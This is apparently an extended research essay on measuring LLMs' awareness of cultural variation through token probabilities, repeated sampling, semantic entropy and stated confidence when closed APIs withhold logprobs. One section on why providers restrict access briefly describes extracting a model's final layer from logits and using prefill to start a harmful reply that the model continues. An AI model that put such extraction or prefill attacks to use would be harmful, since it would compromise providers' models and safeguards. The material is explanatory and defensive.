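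Randomness settings are harder to test because an interface can accept a value and ignore it. For Claude Opus 4.7, OpenRouter accepts a request with a temperature of 0, but the temperature has no effect. LiteLLM, a tool that translates requests between providers' formats, instead documents an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Fable 5.1. Whether an evaluator finds out that a setting is unsupported can therefore depend on the route the request takes. Someone who runs a benchmark through an intermediary may report "temperature 0" when the model never received that setting.

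Researchers can test whether an interface applies the temperature setting by choosing a question to which the model's answers vary at the default setting, then sending it 20 times with the temperature at 0. If the setting works, the answers should be the same or nearly so. The answers need to vary widely at the default setting, because otherwise they could match by chance even if the interface ignores the temperature. If the most common answer comes up half the time by default, 20 identical answers would happen by chance about once in a million attempts. If it comes up 90% of the time, they would happen about one time in eight, and the test shows little. A second test is to send a temperature outside the allowed range. OpenAI's range ends at 2, so an interface that accepts 50 is probably not applying the setting.

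Settings that the provider ignores matter because an estimate made by sampling depends on the temperature and on any cut-off for improbable tokens. A participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* believed that OpenAI had been fixing top_p at 0.98 on these models, regardless of the value the caller sent. If so, an answer with a probability of 0.01 might never appear, no matter how many times the evaluator asked.

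Prefill can also fail silently. If an evaluator supplies "People drive on the", the reply should continue with "left" or "right". If it starts a new sentence instead, the interface has treated those words as an earlier message in the conversation.

Every result should come with the exact model name, the interface, any intermediary and the date. The tests are worth repeating on the day of the evaluation, since a provider can change its interface without renaming the model.

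### What a list of 20 tokens can show

Interfaces that do return probabilities give them as natural logarithms, so an evaluator has to convert them. In Dong's example, a model has to label a sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. The logprobs are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". Raising e to each power gives probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004. They add up to 0.990, which is the option mass. After rescaling them to sum to 1, the entropy is about 0.10 bits.

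This works because all three labels are on the list. Twenty places are plenty for answer letters, for "left" and "right", or for the short lists of colours in GeoMLAMA, although spelling variants of the same answer use up some places. If an option is missing, its probability can't exceed that of the last listed token or the total probability left over. For example, if the listed tokens' probabilities add up to 0.999 and "left" isn't among them, its probability is at most 0.001, and its absence changes the entropy by about 0.01 bits.

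That reassurance depends on a high option mass. If the model is more likely to begin with "Most", "It" or "Depends", both answers may be far down the list or missing from it, and the leftover probability gives no useful limit on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. OpenAI also warns that its interface sometimes returns fewer tokens than requested.

Answers to open questions don't fit in a list of 20 tokens. Suppose a model is asked what people eat for breakfast, and the 20 listed tokens have a total probability of 0.95. The other 0.05 adds 0.38 bits to the entropy if ten tokens share it equally, and 0.71 bits if a thousand do. The list looks the same in both cases, and the gap of 0.33 bits is larger than any of the five country scores that Saha and colleagues reported for Llama.

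The bigger problem is that the list shows only first tokens. The token "ch" could lead to chapati, cheese or chai. To find out which, an evaluator would have to start the reply with that token and read the next list, which requires prefill. Without prefill, the interface shows alternatives only at each step of the reply the model gave. Even some closed questions have too many possible answers for the list. The random-number test from the previous section has 30, and a question about currencies has well over a hundred. O'Reilly's overview likewise finds that 20 tokens are often too few for large classification tasks.

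An evaluator can often rewrite an open question as multiple choice, with a letter for each dish. This makes the list sufficient, but it changes the test because the model now chooses from given options instead of producing its own answer.

### Why providers hold back probabilities

The reply on Google's forum gave no reason for the change. Two explanations are plausible, and both have research or commercial logic behind them.

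Token probabilities reveal information about a model's internal structure. In its final layer, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers, often a few thousand long, by a fixed matrix to produce logits, the scores that determine the probabilities. There is one logit for each token in the vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. Because the list is so much shorter than the vocabulary, the logits can't vary independently, and anyone who collects enough of them can work out the list's length. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models in this way for less than $20. They also found the length of the list in GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

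Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently reached similar results in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096. They also noted that users could apply the same mathematics to detect when a provider had changed a model without announcing it. This would help evaluators, because a cultural score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the model was tested.

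The other explanation is that providers want to prevent copying. A competitor can train a model to imitate another model's output, which is called distillation, and probabilities make each example more informative. A written answer of "right" gives one token, while the probabilities also show that "left" was about half as likely, which would otherwise take dozens of repeated questions to learn. O'Reilly's overview acknowledges this risk and says it also applies to full reasoning, which the major providers replace with summaries. OpenAI lets callers request encrypted reasoning, but evaluators can't read it.

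Prefill also poses a security problem, because an attacker can start a harmful reply and let the model continue it. According to the overview, providers could screen for such attempts with classifiers, as many already do for other attacks.

These are reasonable concerns, but they don't justify the same restriction for everyone. An evaluation of cultural awareness needs far fewer examples than distillation does. Asking GeoMLAMA's 25 questions without a country and for each of five countries, with the options in two orders each time, takes 300 requests.

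### A test that Anthropic could run on its own model

Anthropic has published a study of culture that outsiders can't repeat on its current flagship model. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey and the World Values Survey, with the share of people in each country who chose each answer.

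They compared those shares with the probabilities that an Anthropic model gave to the answer options. To get the probabilities, they began the model's reply with words to the effect of "If I had to choose, my answer would be" and read the probability of each option at that point. The score was one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, so a score of 1 meant that the model's probabilities matched a country's shares exactly.

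With no country in the prompt, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked how someone from a particular country would answer, the model gave a distribution of answers closer to that country's, though sometimes in ways that suggested stereotypes. Translating the questions didn't reliably bring the answers closer to those of the language's speakers.

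The study therefore had the answer probabilities needed to calculate the entropy drop, both with and without a named country, for about a hundred times as many questions as Saha and colleagues used. It didn't report the drop, which would need careful interpretation. Kenyans disagree about politics and religion, so even a model whose probabilities perfectly matched the spread of their opinions would still have considerable entropy, as with Iran's two staple foods.

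Anthropic publicly released the questions and the survey results. Outsiders can't repeat the procedure on Claude Fable 5.2, because the interface rejects the prefilled reply and returns no probabilities. They can only collect written answers and count them. This doesn't make the original study less trustworthy, but only Anthropic can tell how a newer Claude would do on it.

### Access for evaluators

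In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined what access outside research needs and recommended dedicated interfaces that give researchers more than ordinary customers get. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* went further and argued that serious audits need access to weights and internal states, with secure facilities, controlled interfaces and legal agreements expected to limit the risk of leaks.

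The law has moved towards giving access to closed models, mostly to regulators. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through a provider's interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on these models began in August 2026. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act commits signatories to outside evaluation of systemic risks. The four risks it names are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It does not name cultural awareness, and the Act does not give university researchers a right to token probabilities for cultural research.

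Voluntary arrangements have a similar focus. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI safety institute access to major new models for safety research. People who evaluate cultural competence usually have to use the same interface as any paying customer.

### Would answer-option probabilities be enough?

A provider could release much less than a list of 20 tokens and still let evaluators measure the entropy drop. The evaluator would send a question with up to eight lettered answers. The provider would return the probability of each letter and the total probability of all other tokens, so that the evaluator could check the option mass.

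Returning values for only eight fixed letters would largely prevent the leak that Carlini and colleagues found. Their method depends on collecting logits for a large part of the vocabulary. Eight fixed letters use only eight rows of the final matrix, so they can't reveal an internal width in the thousands, however many questions someone asks. The letters would have to stay fixed, because callers who could choose their own answer words could ask about a few at a time and piece together the logits for the rest of the vocabulary. Evaluators would still need to correct for option order.

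Rounding the probabilities would reduce the leak further with little loss of accuracy. Rounding to whole percentages would change the entropy of a two-answer question by less than 0.05 bits. That error is acceptable for a model like A in the driving example, whose entropy drops by 0.79 bits when the question names Kenya, but it would obscure differences as small as most of those in Llama's results.

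Copying is harder to rule out, because the probabilities of answer letters are useful for training a model to take multiple-choice tests. A provider could limit each approved evaluator to a few thousand questions. Releasing probabilities for that many questions seems a small concession, given that these companies already sell the written answers to anyone.

This would be enough to measure variational awareness on closed questions, as long as the model answers without reasoning first, but far too little for auditors who want to study a model's internal states or retrain it.

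The scheme fails when a model reasons before answering, because the probability of the final letter then depends on that reasoning. Suppose a model concludes "right" in half of its runs and "left" in the other half, and gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99 each time. Each run then shows an entropy of 0.08 bits, although the answers across runs have an entropy of 1 bit. To get the correct figure, the evaluator would have to average the probabilities over many runs. Counting the written answers from the same runs would give almost the same result without requiring the provider to release any probabilities.

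## Estimating the probabilities by asking the same question many times

Counting written answers requires only the text that the provider returns. If a model gives "left" a probability of 0.3 and the software draws answers at random according to the model's probabilities, about 30 of every 100 replies will be "left". These counts give a sampled estimate of the answer distribution. This estimate is the closest substitute for token probabilities when calculating the entropy drop, and its errors are mostly predictable.

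### The procedure

1. Fix the prompt, including any system prompt and the instruction to answer in one word.
2. Send the question without a country N times, each time in a new conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them or vary them on purpose.
3. Count the answers. Refusals and replies such as "It depends" get a count of their own.
4. Divide each count by the number of usable answers and compute the entropy of the resulting shares.
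5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each country in the question, and subtract as before.

Suppose that 50 calls asking which side of the road people drive on, with no country named, produce 33 "right", 14 "left" and 3 "Depends". Excluding the "Depends" replies, the shares are 0.70 and 0.30, and the entropy is 0.88 bits. With Kenya named in the question, 50 calls produce 48 "left" and 2 "right", which gives 0.24 bits. The estimated drop in entropy is 0.64 bits.

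Some evaluation software caches replies and returns the stored copy when a request is repeated. Fifty copies of one reply would make the model look perfectly certain, so the evaluator should turn caching off. If the question lists its options, half of the calls can use each order without adding any calls.

One advantage of sampling over reading logits is that it counts the answer the model actually writes, whether or not the first token matches it. Sampling also counts hedges, but they use up calls. If a model writes "Depends" 90% of the time, 50 calls leave about five usable answers. *Survey Response Generation* (2025), which compares ways to get survey answers from models, includes a method that restricts the model to tokens from the permitted options. An evaluator can do something similar where a closed model's interface allows it, but then can't see when the model would have hedged.

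### How wrong the count can be

Sampled entropy is too low on average. In the earlier example, "left" has a probability of 0.3, so ten calls should produce three "left" answers, for an entropy of 0.88 bits. If they produce four, the estimate rises by 0.09 bits, but if they produce two, it falls by 0.16. Chance errors in the shares therefore lower the entropy more than they raise it.

*The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) sets out the standard derivation of this bias's size. An answer with probability p contributes a shortfall of about (1 − p)/(2N) nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The shortfalls for K possible answers add up to about (K − 1)/(2N). *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the same term for a fixed K and a large N. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits.

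| Possible answers | 10 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Part of this bias cancels in Δ, because the entropies with and without a country are both too low. In the Kenya example it cancels almost completely. But if the model is certain about Kenya, its sampled entropy there is correctly zero, so the underestimate for the question without a country carries over fully into Δ. Sampling therefore understates Δ most for an ideal model, which is highly uncertain when no country is named and becomes certain once one is. On a question with five equally likely answers, ten samples could lower such a model's Δ by about 0.3 bits.

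Chance also makes the estimate vary from run to run. The standard error of the share of "left" answers is √(0.3 × 0.7/N), and near 0.3 the entropy changes 1.22 times as fast as the share. The standard error of the entropy is therefore about 0.18 bits with 10 samples and 0.08 with 50. (An exact calculation for 10 samples gives 0.21, because the approximation ignores the curve's bend.)

Sampling can also miss the less likely answer when the model is confident. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.95 for Kenya, all ten replies will be "left" about 60% of the time. The estimated entropy is then zero, although the true entropy is 0.29 bits. With 50 samples, this happens about 8% of the time. If the less likely answer has a probability of 0.01, even 50 samples will miss it 60% of the time, and an evaluator needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

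The simplest correction, Miller–Madow, adds the bias back, taking K as the number of different answers that appeared. For the open driving question with ten samples, it raises the average estimate from 0.80 to 0.87 bits, close to the true 0.88. It can still make the estimate from a particular sample worse. For example, three "left" answers out of ten happen to give exactly 0.88, which the correction raises to 0.95. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, tested several more elaborate corrections at ten samples and note that no method removes the bias for every distribution. The James–Stein estimator, which pulls the observed shares towards an even split, did very well when there were at least as many samples as possible answers, as is the case for most closed questions.

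A bootstrap interval shows how much the estimate could vary. The evaluator draws N answers at random from the N observed ones, putting each back before the next draw, and computes their entropy. The evaluator repeats this 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The interval runs from roughly 0.68 to 0.98 bits for 15 "left" answers out of 50, and from 0 to 1 bit, the full range of possible values, for 3 out of 10.

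The bootstrap fails when all the replies agree, because resampling ten "left" answers can only give ten "left" answers. The interval then runs from zero to zero. A direct calculation reflects the uncertainty better. At 95% confidence, ten identical replies are compatible with a probability of up to 0.26 for the other answer, and so with an entropy of up to 0.83 bits. With fifty identical replies, the limits fall to 0.06 for the probability and 0.32 bits for the entropy.

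### More questions or more samples

These errors apply to a single question, and averaging over many questions shrinks the random part. With the probabilities in the Kenya example, the standard error of the drop for one question about one country is about 0.34 bits with 10 samples and 0.15 with 50. For the average drop over 25 questions, it is about 0.07 bits with 10 samples per question and 0.03 with 50.

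Variation between questions adds more error than sampling does. In the Llama results of Saha and colleagues, which contain no sampling error, this variation alone gives a standard error of about 0.10 bits. Sampling each question 50 times raises it only to 0.105, and sampling ten times raises it to 0.12.

It is therefore usually better to use calls to ask new questions than to repeat old ones more often. If other questions are like the driving example, 125 questions with 10 samples each give a standard error of about 0.054, half that of 25 questions with 50 samples each, for the same number of calls. Adding questions doesn't reduce the bias, though, so ten samples are still too few for questions with five or more options. Fifty questions with 25 samples each would be a reasonable compromise.

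The evaluator can get a confidence interval for the average by resampling whole questions in the bootstrap, keeping all the countries for a question together. Each question's estimate already contains its own sampling error, so the interval reflects both that error and the variation between questions.

It is worth taking extra samples for the question that names no country, because its entropy is used to calculate the drop for every country. An error of 0.08 bits in that entropy shifts all the drops in the same direction.

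### Temperature and cut-offs

All these calculations assume that the replies follow the model's own probabilities, which is true only at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off for improbable tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, the probability of "left" on the open question falls from 0.30 to 0.23, and the entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.78 bits. Taking more samples does not correct this error, because the estimate converges to 0.78 bits.

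The effect on Δ is harder to predict. At a temperature of 0.7, the entropy also falls for Kenya, from 0.29 to 0.11 bits, and for the USA, from 0.08 to 0.02. The average drop for the two countries barely changes, from 0.70 to 0.71. Near a temperature of 0, the model would almost always answer "right" to the open question, and the measure would show no awareness regardless of the logits.

An evaluator who knows the temperature can undo its effect on one-token answers by raising each answer's share of the samples to the power of the temperature and rescaling the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.7, shares of 0.23 and 0.77 return to the original probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70. This method can't restore an answer that never appeared, and it fails for longer replies because the temperature affects every token on the way to the answer.

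A cut-off can make a model look more aware than it is. Suppose top_p is 0.95, so the software keeps only the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches 0.95. On the open question, both answers remain possible. For Kenya, "left" reaches the limit alone, so "right" can never appear. For the USA, "left" is excluded in the same way. Both countries' entropies become zero, and the average drop in entropy rises from 0.70 to 0.88 bits. For a model that gives "right" a probability of 0.97 on the open question, the same cut-off would instead remove the little uncertainty in its answer to that question.

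When a question has many possible answers, a top_p cutoff removes rare ones. If a model names each of ten breakfast dishes with a probability of 0.08 and each of twenty others with a probability of 0.01, a top_p of 0.9 removes ten of the thirty dishes and lowers the entropy by 0.42 bits. The missing dishes could well be those of small cultures, which matter most in a cultural test.

Several flagship models no longer let callers choose these settings. A provider that fixes the temperature at 1 and applies no cut-off gives the evaluator the right settings for the test, but undisclosed settings can make comparisons misleading. If two providers served the same model at temperatures of 1 and 0.7, an evaluator would find a difference of 0.10 bits on the open driving question that has nothing to do with culture. The sampled estimate would still accurately describe the answers that users get.

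### Why reasoning models need repeated runs

For a reasoning model, sampling is necessary even when the evaluator has the logits, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning the model might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain)

An evaluator who reads the token probability after one chain of reasoning gets only the probability of the answer given that chain. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) defines the answer probability as a sum over all possible chains and distinguishes it from the probability of the answer when the model doesn't reason at all. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), which proposes a way to make models favour their most probable answers, also sums over all the chains that end in the same answer. There are too many possible chains to compute the sum exactly, but running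 the model many times and counting its answers estimates it directly.

Reading the probability after a single chain of reasoning usually overstates the model's certainty. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, describes the probabilities of final answers in reasoning models as "heavily saturated", with the uncertainty spread along the chain. Researchers have proposed measures that cover the whole chain but, according to Kumaran, haven't agreed on one. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found the same inflation when models reasoned before choosing an option, and the share of wrong answers given with high confidence went up.

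A single run shows only one answer and can hide how often the model would give a different one. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had the open-weight reasoning model Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate, running each prompt 100 times. On eight prompts, which they picked because the answers varied, the model said yes 46.3% of the time on average.

Turning off a model's reasoning, where the interface allows it, changes the distribution being measured. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared models' answers with people's answers to a survey about purchases, and recommends direct answers over reasoning for reproducing the spread of human responses. On whether people would buy at all, most of the models either gave the same answer every time or reversed the human pattern.

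This points to a weakness in the entropy drop itself. In every chain, a reasoning model might work out that about two-thirds of countries drive on the right, then answer "right" because the prompt allows only one word. Its answers would have zero entropy even though every chain included the variation. Near-zero entropy on the open question means that the probabilities are lopsided if the model doesn't reason, but it may only mean that a reasoning model always picks the majority answer. An evaluator should therefore read any summary of the reasoning that the provider returns, and be slow to conclude from identical answers that the model lacks awareness.

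### Sampled estimates compared with token probabilities

Researchers can check the method on open-weight models, where they can compare the estimates with the actual token probabilities. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes an early check. The researchers wanted to include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a benchmark that needed probabilities, so they asked each question from the MMLU exam 50 times and counted the answers. They tested this substitute on the open-weight Qwen-72B, getting its probabilities both directly and by repeated sampling.

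| Qwen-72B | Accuracy | Prediction set size |
|---|---|---|
| From 50 samples | 70.29% | 2.43 |
| From logits | 73.55% | 2.33 |

The prediction set is the list of options the model can't rule out, built to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the sampled and exact distributions was 0.05, where 0 means identical. Ye and colleagues concluded that the approximation was of high quality.

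A gap of 3.3 percentage points in accuracy is large enough to reverse a ranking if one model's score comes from samples and another's from logits. Fifty draws can put the second most probable option first when the top two are close, which may explain part of the gap. With six options and 50 samples, counting error alone should produce a divergence of only about 0.02. The researchers smoothed the counts so that no option had a probability of zero, which may account for some of the remaining divergence. Because of this smoothing, the larger prediction set is weak evidence about the usual bias, which runs in the opposite direction.

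*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found closer agreement. The study had models answer World Values Survey questions as people from 59 countries. On four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it compared first-token probabilities with 100 replies at a temperature of 1. The similarity score, one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged 0.980, with a median of 0.996, and ranged from 0.960 to 0.992 across the models. The median gap of 0.004 is about what counting error would produce on a question with four options, so for a typical question the two methods agreed as closely as 100 replies allow.

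The two methods probably agreed partly because the models were not reasoning models and the prompt included three solved examples that showed them how to reply with a single letter. Jian and colleagues limit their conclusion to questions with fixed options. They made the comparison to justify reading probabilities instead of paying for repeated calls, but the agreement also supports using repeated calls when the probabilities are withheld.

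Two distributions can have a high similarity score and still differ enough in entropy to affect the entropy drop. If "left" has a share of 30% in one and 16% in the other, their similarity is about 0.98, but their entropies are 0.88 and 0.63 bits. An evaluator who wants to validate sampling for measuring the entropy drop should therefore compare the entropies.

The number of samples needed grows with the number of possible outcomes, so a question with two answers needs far fewer than a choice from a whole vocabulary. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) tests whether a given model wrote a text, which requires the probability of each token in it. When these probabilities were estimated by sampling, it took about 1,000 samples to nearly match the results from exact probabilities in most settings, and some settings may need more.

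### Answers in the model's own words

Multiple-choice options show the model the possible answers. An open-ended question, such as what people eat for breakfast, reveals less, but the replies differ in wording as well as content. For example, "rice porridge" and "a bowl of congee" should count as one answer.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to handle replies that differ in wording but mean the same thing. The evaluator samples several replies, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two replies are usually grouped together if a second language model judges that each implies the other. The original method weights the groups by the replies' probabilities, but closed models withhold these, so the evaluator counts the replies in each group instead.

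The bias gets worse here, because nobody knows how many possible answers there are. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, consider a case in which the second most common answer is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. With more than four possible answers, ten samples, the usual number in research on semantic entropy, can be expected to miss at least one. Ye and colleagues had the same problem with 20 replies to each trivia question. Their prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time but did so less often for all seven models, partly because the right answer sometimes wasn't among the 20 replies.

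The Chao–Shen correction, which comes from ecology, estimates what the sample has missed from the answers that appeared only once. If f of the N replies are one of a kind, the answers seen so far have an estimated total probability of C = 1 − f/N. The corrected entropy, where p is each answer's observed share, is

H = −Σ Cp log₂(Cp) / [1 − (1 − Cp)^N]

Suppose ten replies about breakfast give eggs four times, porridge three times, and rice, toast and noodles once each. Plain counting gives an entropy of 2.05 bits. Three of the ten replies appear only once, so C is 0.7, and the corrected entropy is 2.62 bits.

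McCabe and colleagues compared ten-sample estimates with a reference computed from 100 samples and the models' own probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions, many of which have several right answers, the mean squared error was 1.68 with plain counting, 1.06 with Chao–Shen, and 0.80 with their own variant, which also uses how strongly the replies imply one another. Chao–Shen gives no value when every reply is different, which can easily happen with a question about breakfasts, but the variant still works. McCabe and Huang later proposed an estimator called SENECA. When there were more possible answers than samples, it had the lowest average error in ten-sample simulations for all eight families of distributions they tried. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to address the same shortage of samples.

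No correction can determine how finely to group the replies. Ten replies made up of four "eggs" and two each of "chapati", "paratha" and "naan" have an entropy of 1.92 bits. Grouping the three breads as "flatbread" lowers it to 0.97 bits. The choice of grouping affects Δ because a model may give more detail once the question names a country. It might answer "rice" or "bread" to the open question, and "idli", "dosa" or "poha" when asked about India. The entropy would then rise even though the model had learned more about India than about breakfast in general. The evaluator has to choose the level of detail in advance and apply it to both versions of the question.

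### Grouping answers in several languages

Cultural tests often run in several languages, and the method for grouping replies has to work in all of them. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) used semantic entropy in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They turned each reply into a list of numbers with LaBSE, a model that represents sentences from different languages in the same way, and grouped replies whose lists were similar enough. Native speakers helped choose the similarity threshold.

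The study tested whether semantic entropy and two other methods could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The models made many more mistakes in languages with less training text, but the methods' ability to detect mistakes often fell several times less than the models' accuracy did. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about how well answers can be grouped by meaning in those languages. Most of the questions asked for short facts, such as capitals and official languages, where two names are clearly the same or different. The models also answered in the language of the prompt, so the study did not test whether a Hindi reply and an English reply with the same meaning would be grouped together.

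Grouping answers by similarity could merge opposite answers to the driving question if the threshold is too loose, because "People drive on the left" and "People drive on the right" differ by only one word. Before using any grouping method, an evaluator should try it on pairs like this in every language of the test.

A language model can do the grouping instead, but it may be less reliable in some languages than in others. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) had models accept or reject candidate answers to exam questions in many languages. When the model Jev judged an answer differently than it had in English, the change was usually a new mistake, and more of these mistakes were wrong answers accepted than right answers rejected. Its consistency with English trailed GPT-6.1's by more in languages with less training text. Grouping replies is a different task, but if a model is similarly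 lenient about whether two replies match, it will merge different answers and understate the entropy. A comparison between languages would then partly measure how lenient the model is in each one. Having a speaker of each language group a few hundred replies by hand would show how large the problem is.

### The number of calls

The 25-question test that Saha and colleagues ran has 150 prompts, counting the versions with and without a country. Sampling each prompt 50 times takes 7,500 calls per model, whereas reading token probabilities takes 150, one per prompt.

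The larger design from ICML 2026, which covers 170 countries and nine areas of life, takes 76,500 calls per model with one question per area and 50 samples per question. Also asking each question without naming a country adds only 450 calls. With five questions per area, the total for both versions is 384,750 calls.

Reasoning makes each call more expensive. If a model writes 500 tokens before each answer, it produces 3.75 million tokens on the 25-question test and about 38 million on the larger one. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, the tests cost about $38 and $380. Cost should rarely prevent someone from running the smaller test, but the larger one can exceed a customer's daily request limit.

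Free-text answers also have to be grouped by meaning. Fifty replies form 1,225 pairs, so comparing every pair for 150 prompts takes 183,750 comparisons. Each comparison takes two judgements if the evaluator checks whether each reply implies the other. Merging identical replies first removes most of this work. If the 50 replies to a prompt contain only eight different wordings, 28 pairs remain.

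## Asking the model how sure it is and how much cultures differ

An evaluator can ask the model for a confidence score or a whole distribution of answers, instead of asking the same question 50 times and counting the responses. This takes a single call and works on any closed model. But the model generates these numbers as text, and they may have little to do with the token probabilities behind its answer.

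### What each question can measure

An evaluator can ask the model how confident it is: "Which side do people drive on in Kenya, and how likely is it, from 0 to 100, that your answer is right?" They can also ask how much the answer varies between countries: "In what share of the world's countries do people drive on the left?"

A model's stated confidence has a clear meaning when the question names a country, because the question then has a right answer, but it is ambiguous otherwise. If a model answers "right" when asked which side of the road people drive on, it could report 100, because most countries drive on the right, or 65, because that is roughly the chance that the answer holds where the user lives. Both are sensible, and the number alone doesn't show which interpretation applies. Stated confidence can therefore test whether a model is certain once the question names a country, but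 it is a poor test of whether the model was uncertain before the country was named.

The question about variation covers that missing part. Saha and colleagues also describe variational awareness as the ability to represent the possible answers and estimate their probabilities reasonably, if not accurately. A model shows this ability when it estimates that about a third of countries drive on the left. There is a precedent in psychology. In 2013, Leung and colleagues, whom Saha and colleagues cite, assessed people's meta-cultural knowledge by how accurately they estimated the proportions of a culture's members who hold particular beliefs and preferences. An evaluator can ask a model the same kind of question.

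The drawback is that the question reveals part of the answer, namely that people in some countries drive on the left. The entropy drop tests for uncertainty without hinting at it in the prompt, whereas a question about variation shows only what the model can report once the prompt has raised the subject.

An evaluator can also compute an entropy drop from the model's stated reports. The evaluator asks the model to divide 100 points among the possible answers, first without naming a country and then naming one, and compares the entropy of the two sets of shares. The 25-question test then takes 150 calls instead of the 7,500 that sampling needs.

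### Calibration error

If a model reports 80% confidence on a hundred answers, about 80 of them should be right. Calibration error measures how far a model departs from this. The usual version, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, typically ten bins of equal width. In each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then it averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

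ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 20 questions about local customs.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 10 | 95% | 4 | 40% | 55 |
| 70–80% | 6 | 75% | 3 | 50% | 25 |
| 50–60% | 4 | 55% | 2 | 50% | 5 |

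The calibration error is (10 × 55 + 6 × 25 + 4 × 5) / 20, or 36 points. This equals the model's average confidence (81%) minus its overall accuracy (45%), because the model is overconfident in every bin.

A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence is uninformative. If the model reported 45% for every answer, its error would be zero, but a user couldn't use that confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If all answers in a bin count as equally confident, the model in the table scores about 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

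### Confident mistakes about local facts

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration error on cultural questions. Its benchmark has 1,064 questions in 11 languages: English, Chinese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian and Spanish. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources instead of translating them from English. Each question has one short answer that doesn't change over time. The subjects include history, beliefs, customs, idioms and cultural symbols.

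In the main test, 21 models answered every question five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 67.9% of its answers right, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also marked the answers, which is a potential conflict of interest. However, its marks matched human marks on 98% of a sample of 600 and were no more lenient towards its own answers.

In the confidence test, models had to give an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100 in the same reply. Most were badly overconfident. When they gave a score above 90, they were right only 20% to 50% of the time. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, had the lowest calibration error that Chen and colleagues report, 34.1 points. They call this reasonable calibration, which is generous because the error is so close to that of the invented model above. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 39.1 points and Qwen3-Next had 68.2.

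Much of the difference between models comes from accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. The last column of the table gives this sum, calculated from the two published figures.

| Model | Accuracy in the main test | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.5 | 34.1 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 39.1 | 107 |
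| Doubao-2.0-lite | 38.3 | 56.8 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.0 | 58.9 | 98 |
| Qwen3-Next | 24.9 | 68.2 | 93 |

These figures imply that three of the models reported an average confidence between 93% and 98%. Qwen3-Next has the largest calibration error of the three because it got the fewest answers right, even though its implied confidence is the lowest. Only GPT-5.2 appears to have reported noticeably lower confidence.

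Gemini's sum is impossible, since confidence can't average more than 100%. Gemini was probably less accurate in the confidence test than in the main one. It could instead have been underconfident on many questions, but that doesn't fit the paper's account of it. The confidence test had its own prompt, and scores also differ between other parts of the study. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, got 18.5% in a test of web search. The sums are therefore rough for every model.

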